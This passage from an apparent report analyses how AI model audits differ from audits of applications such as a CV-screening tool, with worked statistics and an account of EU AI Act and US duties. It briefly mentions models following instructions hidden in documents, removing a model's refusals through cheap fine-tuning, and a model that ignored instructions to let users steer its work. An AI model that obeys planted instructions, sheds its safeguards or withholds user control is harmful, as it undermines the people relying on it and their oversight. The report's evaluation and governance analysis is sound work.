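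The British public knew the least about medicine and gained nothing. Perhaps medical students know enough to describe a case well and recognise a good answer, while experienced doctors know enough to overrule it, but none of these trials tested that idea. The trials with published comparisons of model and user mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be better at getting missing facts from their users. An auditor of a health chatbot shouldn't reuse the old percentages, but can copy the design, which measures the model alone, people alone and the two together on the same cases.

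### What does carry over

Some results from the same experiments held up when the scaffold changed. GPT-4 on its own scored 92% in one diagnostic trial and 87% to 90% in the other, on the same cases but with different instructions and a year between them. Its ability was fairly stable, but how much it helped the doctors varied. Karvonen and Marks calculated their directions for race and sex from synthetic examples and found that changing them worked on real CVs, for different companies, and when the only clue was a college. The models evidently represented race and sex in a similar way whatever the prompt, but the prompt strongly affected how much this influenced the decision.

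Failures can also persist. In all 60 of its conversations, Llama 4 Scout never let the user inspect or redirect how it worked, even in the 15 where the scaffold told it to propose a plan and wait. This is fairly good evidence of a real limitation, but 15 conversations is a small sample, and the true rate at which the model gives users that control under those instructions could still be as high as 18%.

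Results about a model's knowledge and abilities, such as what text it has memorised, thus seem to carry over to an application better than results about how it treats people or how well people use it. This rule of thumb is based on a handful of studies, and a scaffold can still supply an ability the model lacks, for example by translating Polish CVs into English before the model reads them.

Lum and colleagues want to keep simple benchmarks, partly because longer, realistic tasks can hide abilities that a simple test would reveal. A long task also tests whether the model understands complicated instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that tests with fixed inputs are a useful and often necessary proxy for what a model can do. Such tests are easy to repeat across models, and they are the only evidence available before anyone has built an application.

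A vendor can sensibly use model results for screening, provided that it screens on the right properties. Suppose it has ten candidate models and can test only three of them inside its tool. It can safely drop models that are too slow or can't read the languages its applicants write in, but it shouldn't use an abstract bias score to cut the list. If that score is unrelated to bias in the tool, the three remaining models will include the least biased one only 30% of the time. The vendor would do better to pick the three on ability and price, and measure bias inside the tool.

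A bad result in a model test is more useful than a good one. If a provider reports that its model often follows instructions hidden in documents, the vendor knows to try that attack on its own tool first. If the provider reports no problem, the vendor still has to try the attack, but perhaps later.

### Tracing a failure to the model or the scaffold

When an application fails, the people responsible for it usually start by blaming one part. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts 15 kinds of failure by where they arise: five in the model's reasoning, five in the text it receives, and five in the surrounding system, for example when the model calls a tool that has changed. According to Vinay, engineers often blame the model when the cause is a pair of conflicting instructions or a broken tool. Vinay also calls all 15 system failures and not model failures, which is hard to reconcile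 with a category for errors that occur even when the prompt is correct. Changing one part at a time might identify the cause of a particular failure, which arguing about its category won't do.

Suppose a screening tool keeps passing applicants who lack a driving licence that the job requires. The vendor writes a safeguard, an instruction that makes the model find and quote the line about the licence before it scores the CV. It then runs the same CVs through two models, with and without the safeguard. The failure rates in this invented example are:

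| | Plain | With the safeguard | Effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 3% | 9 points fewer failures |
| Model B | 10% | 9% | 1 point fewer failures |
| Better model | B, by 2 points | A, by 6 points | |

A vendor that compared only the plain models would choose B and have three times as many failures as necessary. A vendor that tested the safeguard only on B would discard it as worthless, even though it removes three-quarters of A's failures.

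The table also shows why "is it the model or the scaffold?" may have no single answer. With the safeguard in place, replacing A with B adds 6 points of failures. Without it, the same replacement removes 2. The difference between the safeguard's two effects, 9 − 1 = 8 points, belongs to neither part alone. Statisticians call this an interaction. The vendor can still decide what to do by starting from the configuration it actually runs:

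| What the vendor runs now | Failures | Most useful single change | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, plain | 12% | Add the safeguard | 3% |
| Model B, plain | 10% | Neither helps much, so change both | 3% |
| Model B with the safeguard | 9% | Switch to model A | 3% |
| Model A with the safeguard | 3% | Neither, so look for another safeguard | Unknown |

The vendor running model B without the safeguard is the most easily misled. If it changes one thing at a time, as careful engineers do, it will find that adding the safeguard barely helps and that switching to model A makes matters worse. It may then give up without trying both changes together, which is the best configuration.

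If the vendor has to stay with model B, perhaps because of a contract, it needs to know why the safeguard does so little. It used the same CVs in every cell, so it can compare B's results on each CV with and without the safeguard. Out of 1,000 CVs, B failed on 100 without the safeguard and on 90 with it. The safeguard may have corrected 10 failures and left the other 90 untouched, which would suggest that B mostly ignores the instruction. The vendor could then move the check out of the prompt and into ordinary software that searches the CV for a licence. Or the safeguard may have corrected 60 failures and caused 50 new ones, say because B now accepts any line that mentions a vehicle. In that case B is following the instruction, and better wording may be enough.

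To detect an interaction of 8 points with 80% power at the 5% level, the vendor needs about 380 CVs per cell, or about 1,500 results in all. With 100 per cell, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 19 points, so the vendor could not tell whether there was an interaction. Establishing B's 2-point lead over A in the plain test would take about 3,800 CVs per model, so a vendor with 400 CVs should treat the plain models as tied. These figures assume separate samples. Using the same CVs throughout will usually reduce the number needed.

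If all four cells show about the same failure rate on the same CVs, the vendor should read the exact text the models received. The program that converts PDFs to text may have dropped the line about the licence, and neither a new model nor a new instruction would restore it. A quick check is to paste in the correct text by hand and see whether the failures stop.

Real scaffolds have more than one removable part. With five parts, each either on or off, there are 32 scaffolds to test per model. The vendor can reduce this to seven by testing only the complete scaffold, the plain model, and the complete scaffold with each part removed in turn. This smaller set can miss parts that matter only in combination, as written reasoning and the top-10% instruction did in the work of Karvonen and Marks. The vendor should therefore also test any pair of parts it has reason to think affect each other.

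A provider can run the same experiment on its own side of the API. Lin suggests asking which behaviours change when someone applies or removes the model's later training but keeps the external filters the same. If customers complain after an update that changed both, the provider can test the old weights with the new filters and the new weights with the old filters. A vendor can't do this because it sees only the combined result, so it has to ask the provider which of the two changed.

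People can be the third factor. Suppose recruiters catch 80% of the wrongly passed applicants before the interview. Model A with the safeguard would then let through 0.6% and model B 1.8%. But the catch rate may depend on the model. If B quotes a convincing but irrelevant line from the CV as proof of a licence, recruiters may accept its answer more readily than one with no quotation. The auditor should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each combination of model and safeguard.

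## Who is legally responsible for which audit

In the European Union, who has a duty to look for failures in an AI model or application depends mainly on the AI Act, a 2024 law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers anyone who supplies AI models or systems in the EU, wherever the supplier is established. An "AI system" in the Act is roughly an application. The Act uses "provider" both for a company that supplies a system and for one that supplies a model, so in the hiring case the vendor and the model company are both providers, with different duties.

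### Purpose for applications, capability for models

Whether the strictest rules apply to an application depends on its intended purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the screening tool is high-risk whichever model it uses. The rules for models apply before anyone has chosen a use. A commentary by Mondaq (2026), which publishes lawyers' articles, compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a very capable model to a jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

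To identify general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely mainly on computing power. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model trained with ten times that much computing power only to play chess would not count. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't.

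The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider has extra duties to address "systemic risk", meaning risks of harm on the scale of the whole EU market. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold the same way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities.

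Wang, Selbst and colleagues objected to thresholds based on computing power because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. The Act partly addresses this objection by treating the threshold as a presumption that a provider can try to rebut. It also limits the heaviest duties on model providers to harms that an auditor would look for in the model anyway, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Discrimination in hiring, which depends on the vacancy and the recruiters, falls mainly under the rules for applications.

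### What the model provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

The screening-tool vendor benefits most from the second set of documents, which must give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable it to meet its own legal duties. The file for the authorities must include the results of the provider's evaluations. The Commission's list of what goes to vendors covers intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about the data, but not test results. A provider that knows its model reads Polish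 CVs badly should disclose that as a limitation, but it may give the vendor only a sentence about the problem, without the error rates.

A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and architecture, is exempt from both kinds of documentation. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A vendor that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have to find the model's weaknesses itself, though it can inspect and retrain the weights.

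Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, run adversarial tests on them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These evaluations are the Act's nearest equivalent to a model audit, but the provider runs them or chooses who does, so they lack the independence an audit needs.

Under an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Commission can check a model independently of its provider, either by evaluating it directly or by appointing independent experts. It can get access through an API or by other means, including source code. Model providers must therefore give the public some evidence about their models, but they are not automatically required to provide an independent audit.

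### What the vendor and the employer owe

From December 2027, the vendor of a high-risk system will have to manage the system's risks, check its data for possible bias, and keep technical documentation. The system will have to log its operation, allow human oversight, and be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Before selling it, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

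Under the EU AI Act, vendors of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act requires outside assessment mostly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need it under other laws. An employer that buys a hiring tool with a European conformity declaration is therefore relying on the vendor's own assessment, which covers a wide range of properties. New York City's bias-audit rule requires an independent auditor, but the audit covers only one kind of disparity.

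The employer, as deployer, will have to follow the vendor's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Employers often underestimate how much of the evidence they have to collect themselves. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a consultant who helps deployers prepare, lists "That is the vendor's job" as the misconception behind the first of five common gaps. The vendor can test how a hiring tool scores a CV, but only the employer knows at what score its recruiters stopped reading, how often they overruled a score, and whom they hired.

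### How a company becomes a provider

An employer can take on a vendor's duties without writing any software. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

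The rule about purpose also covers general-purpose systems, so it may apply to an employer whose recruiter turns ChatGPT into a hiring tool by pasting in forty CVs. On a strict reading, the employer would then have all the obligations of a vendor of hiring software, including the conformity assessment. A court might decide that one prompt does not change a system's intended purpose, but an employer that tells all its recruiters to work this way would find it harder to make that argument.

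The original provider must normally help a company that takes over its role. Under the July amendments, this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. An application auditor would ask for much the same. The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can write that into its terms, and an employer that ignores the terms could take on all of a provider's duties without a right to this help.

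A different paragraph of the same article covers vendors that build on someone else's model from the start. It requires the vendor and the model provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The law exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Oddly, providers of small open models need not write documentation for vendors, but they apparently need a written agreement with any vendor that uses their model in a high-risk product, including vendors that downloaded it without telling them.

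A vendor that trains the model further could also become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model of a given size, computing power grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text processed. If the original provider trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the vendor would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Training it on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would use 100 million tokens, about 1/50,000 of that amount.

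If the vendor doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines use the legal threshold for the model's class instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the cutoff is then a third of 10²³ operations. A vendor that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its own changes and new training data.

The one-third compute threshold is a weak guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company can remove a model's refusals with a little further training, using far less than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The guidelines' underlying criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat that company as a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

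A vendor can become a model provider without changing the model. If the original developer has clearly barred others from distributing or using its model in the EU, the Commission treats the company that brings it into the EU inside a product as the provider. A vendor should therefore check the model's licence for such an exclusion before selling to a European employer.

The Commission's guidelines also treat every version that a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. The provider must keep that model's documentation up to date and keep assessing any systemic risks it has. For an auditor, however, each version is a new target, so a vendor that receives the documentation should check which version the test descriptions refer to.

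### The model comes under supervision first

The duties start on different dates. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, delayed many of the duties in July 2026.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules that make chatbots identify themselves as AI |
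| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms both postponed high-risk dates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written when the delay was still a proposal, notes that the delay does not directly affect the office's powers over models.

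The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, used those powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Another Mondaq article (2026) gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, had told Euractiv by 26 August that the requests had gone out that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from her LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published the following weekend, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

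More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside recommendations and how they monitor their models after release. The first two questions are relevant to arrangements like the embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn.

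If a provider's answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model, order the provider to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies when turnover is above €500 million. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with providers as the first choice and formal powers as a fallback.

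The AI Office has few staff for this. In July 2026 it had 145 in total, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That makes sense for the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but a vendor whose smaller supplier sends poor documentation would be less likely to get help.

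For the 16 months from August 2026, the Commission can examine the model behind a screening tool, but no authority can enforce the Act's high-risk rules against the tool itself. For faults such as discrimination, which auditors can find mainly in the application, the rules for applications should have come first. Once the high-risk rules start, most of them will not apply to tools already on sale until their design changes significantly.

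Supervising the model first makes some sense, because a vendor needs information from the model provider before it can assess its tool properly. But a vendor using a model from before August 2025 may not get the model's documentation until August 2027, only four months before the vendor's own duties begin.

Other laws already apply to the tool. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they significantly affect people, and equality laws forbid discriminatory hiring whatever tools the employer uses. The AI Act also lets member states keep or pass rules that protect workers better. A European employer that waits until December 2027 to test its hiring for bias is therefore taking a legal risk.

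### Who supervises when one company makes both

The AI Office alone supervises model providers' compliance with their duties. National authorities supervise most applications, but the European Commission's *Article 75* makes an exception when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the application, and a similar one for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

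| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises an independent employer or other deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that a vendor builds on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring tool that a model company builds on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
| Medical device that a model company builds on its own model | National authority | National authority |
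| Assistant built into a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority |

National authorities remain responsible for medical devices because the exception does not cover products that already have their own EU safety laws. It also does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, the courts, or certain police, border and financial bodies.

Having one supervisor for both the model and the application makes it easier to trace the source of a problem. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own model and the tool discriminates, the AI Office can demand evidence about the model and the instructions and find out which is responsible. If the model and the application belong to different companies, a national authority starts with the application's vendor and may not get enough information about the model. It can then ask the AI Office to obtain what it needs, and the Office must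 supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority that suspects a problem with a tool the AI Office supervises can also ask the Office to investigate, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

Neither arrangement puts the whole hiring process under one supervisor. Even when the AI Office supervises a model company's tool, a national authority supervises the employer that uses it and will have to ask how recruiters use the scores.

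### Complaining about a supplier

A vendor that gets too little information from its model provider can complain to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the vendor must identify itself, show that it builds on the model, and give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. Supporting documents are optional but welcome. The channel covers breaches of the model provider's duties, including those on documentation, copyright and, for the most advanced models, evaluation and risk reduction.

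A vendor has no case against a model's provider simply because the model performs badly. Suppose the model scores CVs in Polish too low. The vendor has a case if the provider knew about the problem and left it out of its documentation, since the vendor then lacked a good understanding of the model's limitations. If the documentation disclosed the problem and the vendor ignored it, the vendor is at fault.

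Complaining to the Commission also carries a commercial risk for the vendor. The Commission handles complaints in confidence, but the supplier may recognise the vendor from the details of the dispute, and the vendor may have nowhere else to buy a model of the same quality. A vendor in that position could collect its own evidence before complaining, such as dated requests for information and test results.

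The employer has no comparable way to complain about the model provider, because it builds nothing on the model. The AI Office's general complaint tool does not cover the model provider's duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The employer has to either persuade its vendor to complain or take its concerns to a national authority itself.

### The case against X

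The Commission can also act on a product without first showing that anyone broke the rules for models. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over Grok, the platform's AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Manipulated sexual images, and possibly child sexual abuse material, had appeared on X. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create.

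The choice of law affects what is examined. A model audit might measure how often Grok's image model turns a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. An investigation of the platform can also cover who can use the tool, how far the images spread, and how quickly moderators remove them. X could fail on those points even if the model usually refused such requests. It could also reduce the harm without retraining the model, for example by limiting who may edit photographs of real people.

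Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a model can't tell whether the person in a picture consented, so a provider that relies on the model alone will probably have to refuse all sexual images of real people. A provider could instead verify consent in the application, but would then need evidence that the check works.

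### The United States

US federal authorities have intervened in the release of models, but under much less settled law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The result is a licensing system in practice, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

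An export-control order can stop a model quickly, which matters if the danger is real. But a vendor whose screening tool ran on a withdrawn model would have had to switch models, and its audit would have lapsed because the configuration had changed. The vendor would still have learned nothing about how the model treats applicants. The EU's rules are slower, but they require the provider to give the vendor some information about the model.

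Congress may create a more regular system. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. The EU's 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion.

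Rules for applications come mostly from laws that don't mention general-purpose models, such as federal discrimination law and the New York City and Illinois rules on hiring software. Much as in Europe, the regulation of medical products depends on their intended use. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with exceptions for some lower-risk software. A diagnostic product can therefore need clearance when a hiring tool or a chatbot that makes no medical claims, built on the same model, does not.

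An American employer faces more immediate legal exposure for its hiring tool than the model provider does, and has fewer rights to information from the provider. The employer can ask for information in its contract with the vendor, but these rules don't require the model provider to answer the vendor.

### Who can prove, repair and pay in the hiring case

An allocation of duties works well if the responsible party can find the fault and correct it. The screening tool could discriminate against women in several ways, each with a different answer:

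| Fault | Who holds the evidence | Who can repair it | Who answers for it in the EU | Who answers for it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks down women's names under most instructions | Provider has the internals, and the vendor can detect the gap with paired CVs | Provider, or the vendor by changing models | Provider for its documentation now, and vendor for the tool from December 2027 | Employer, and possibly the vendor |
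| The vendor's instructions penalise gaps in employment | Vendor has the instructions, and the employer has the selection rates | Vendor | Vendor from December 2027, and employer under equality law now | Employer, and possibly the vendor |
| Recruiters never open CVs that score below 70 | Employer | Employer | Employer, under existing law now and as deployer from December 2027 | Employer |
| The provider changes the model and scores shift | Provider knows of the change, and the vendor's logs show its effect | Vendor, by retesting or keeping the old version if the provider allows | Provider for up-to-date documentation now, and vendor for the tool from December 2027 | Employer, which may try to recover the cost by contract |

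The EU's future division of responsibility suits a fault like the instructions that penalise career breaks, because the vendor wrote them, can rescore CVs without them and will have a duty to look for the problem. The American division suits it badly. The employer may know from its impact ratio that women do worse, but it can't read the instructions unless the vendor agrees. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are trying to hold the vendor responsible as well. If they succeed, vendors will have a stronger reason to examine their own tools.

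Both systems sensibly make the employer responsible for the cutoff of 70, which the employer chose and can change. Both work less well when the problem is in the model. An American employer cannot inspect or repair the model. A European vendor will be responsible for the finished tool but, unless the provider cooperates, can only detect the gap and switch models.

Whoever is legally responsible for an audit usually pays for the tests, though a vendor can pass the cost on in its prices. Any fine goes into public funds, and a rejected job applicant receives none of it. Compensation usually depends on other laws, and applicants are most likely to seek it from the employer because they know its name and may never learn which vendor or model it used.

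The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will not fill the gap, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from its manufacturer. A patient injured by a faulty medical product could use it, but an applicant who lost an interview could not. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, according to Agent Liability EU (2026), an anonymous site that tracks these deadlines.

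### Arguments for burdening the model provider

It can be much cheaper for a model's provider to test it once than for every vendor building on it to repeat the test. Suppose 400 vendors build on one model and it costs €20,000 to check whether the model follows instructions hidden in documents. If each vendor ran the check, they would spend €8 million in total to learn much the same thing. The provider could instead run it once for €20,000 and publish the result, so that vendors could spend their money on their own safeguards. The provider also knows the training data, sees attacks on many customers and can repair the model for all of them.

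A related argument for legal duties is that a small vendor lacks the bargaining power to get access to weights or a promise to keep a version available. If the law leaves everything to contracts, the provider can forbid risky uses and disclaim the consequences, and the exception to the duty to help in Article 25 gives it a reason to do so. Legal duties give the vendor a minimum that it doesn't have to bargain for.

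But testing once works only for properties that stay the same across applications. Karvonen and Marks found bias only after they added realistic company details to the prompt. A provider that tested with short prompts could tell all 400 vendors that it found no bias, which would mislead those whose instructions bring the bias out. Even if the provider tested with more prompts, it couldn't cover instructions that nobody has written yet.

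Broad liability could also change what providers sell. A provider that must pay for every misuse has a reason to refuse whole categories of legitimate work, demand detailed knowledge of its customers' business, or stop publishing model weights. Large providers could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. These effects would be much weaker under a duty to disclose known faults, which wouldn't make providers pay for outcomes they don't control.

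### Arguments for burdening the deployer

The employer decides whether to use the tool, for which jobs and with what human review. It also has the selection rates, and it can correct an unfair decision by interviewing the applicant. Existing discrimination law holds the employer responsible, and it would be strange if using software removed that responsibility when the employer would have to defend the same decision made by a recruiter.

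Liability also gives the employer a reason to press the vendor for evidence, and the vendor a reason to press the model provider. This only works if each company can get answers and could manage without its supplier. The employer deals with the vendor and may not know which model provider to ask, a problem Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the "accountability horizon". An employer with four vacancies a year can't do much auditing itself either, because it would have too few applicants to detect anything but a huge gap between groups.

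Liability can discourage testing. An employer that calculates an impact ratio of 0.75 creates a record that an applicant's lawyer can use, while one that never calculates it can plead ignorance. Requiring employers to measure and keep records removes much of the advantage of not testing, but only if someone checks that they comply, as New York's weak enforcement shows.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Applied to the hiring tool, this principle suggests that the employer should be responsible for the cutoff, the vendor for its instructions and the provider for faults in the model that affect every product built on it. This assumes that people can tell the faults apart, which could be difficult because AI systems keep changing and, as *How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value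 Chain* points out, combine models, cloud services and data from different companies.

Most cases will therefore need a main duty-holder who can trace the fault. For a hiring tool, the vendor is the best candidate because it can test several models, see its own instructions and compare results across customers. The EU reasonably gives it most of the duties. The vendor still needs information from the provider and data on outcomes from the employer, but the written agreement under Article 25 covers only its relationship with the provider.

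Until those rules apply, an employer can write the missing duties into its contract with the vendor. The contract can require the vendor to give notice before the model or its instructions change, since the employer may otherwise learn of a change only when its selection rates shift. It can also let an auditor submit test CVs through the live tool and let the employer keep logs for as long as applicants can sue. It should specify who pays for the retest after a change.
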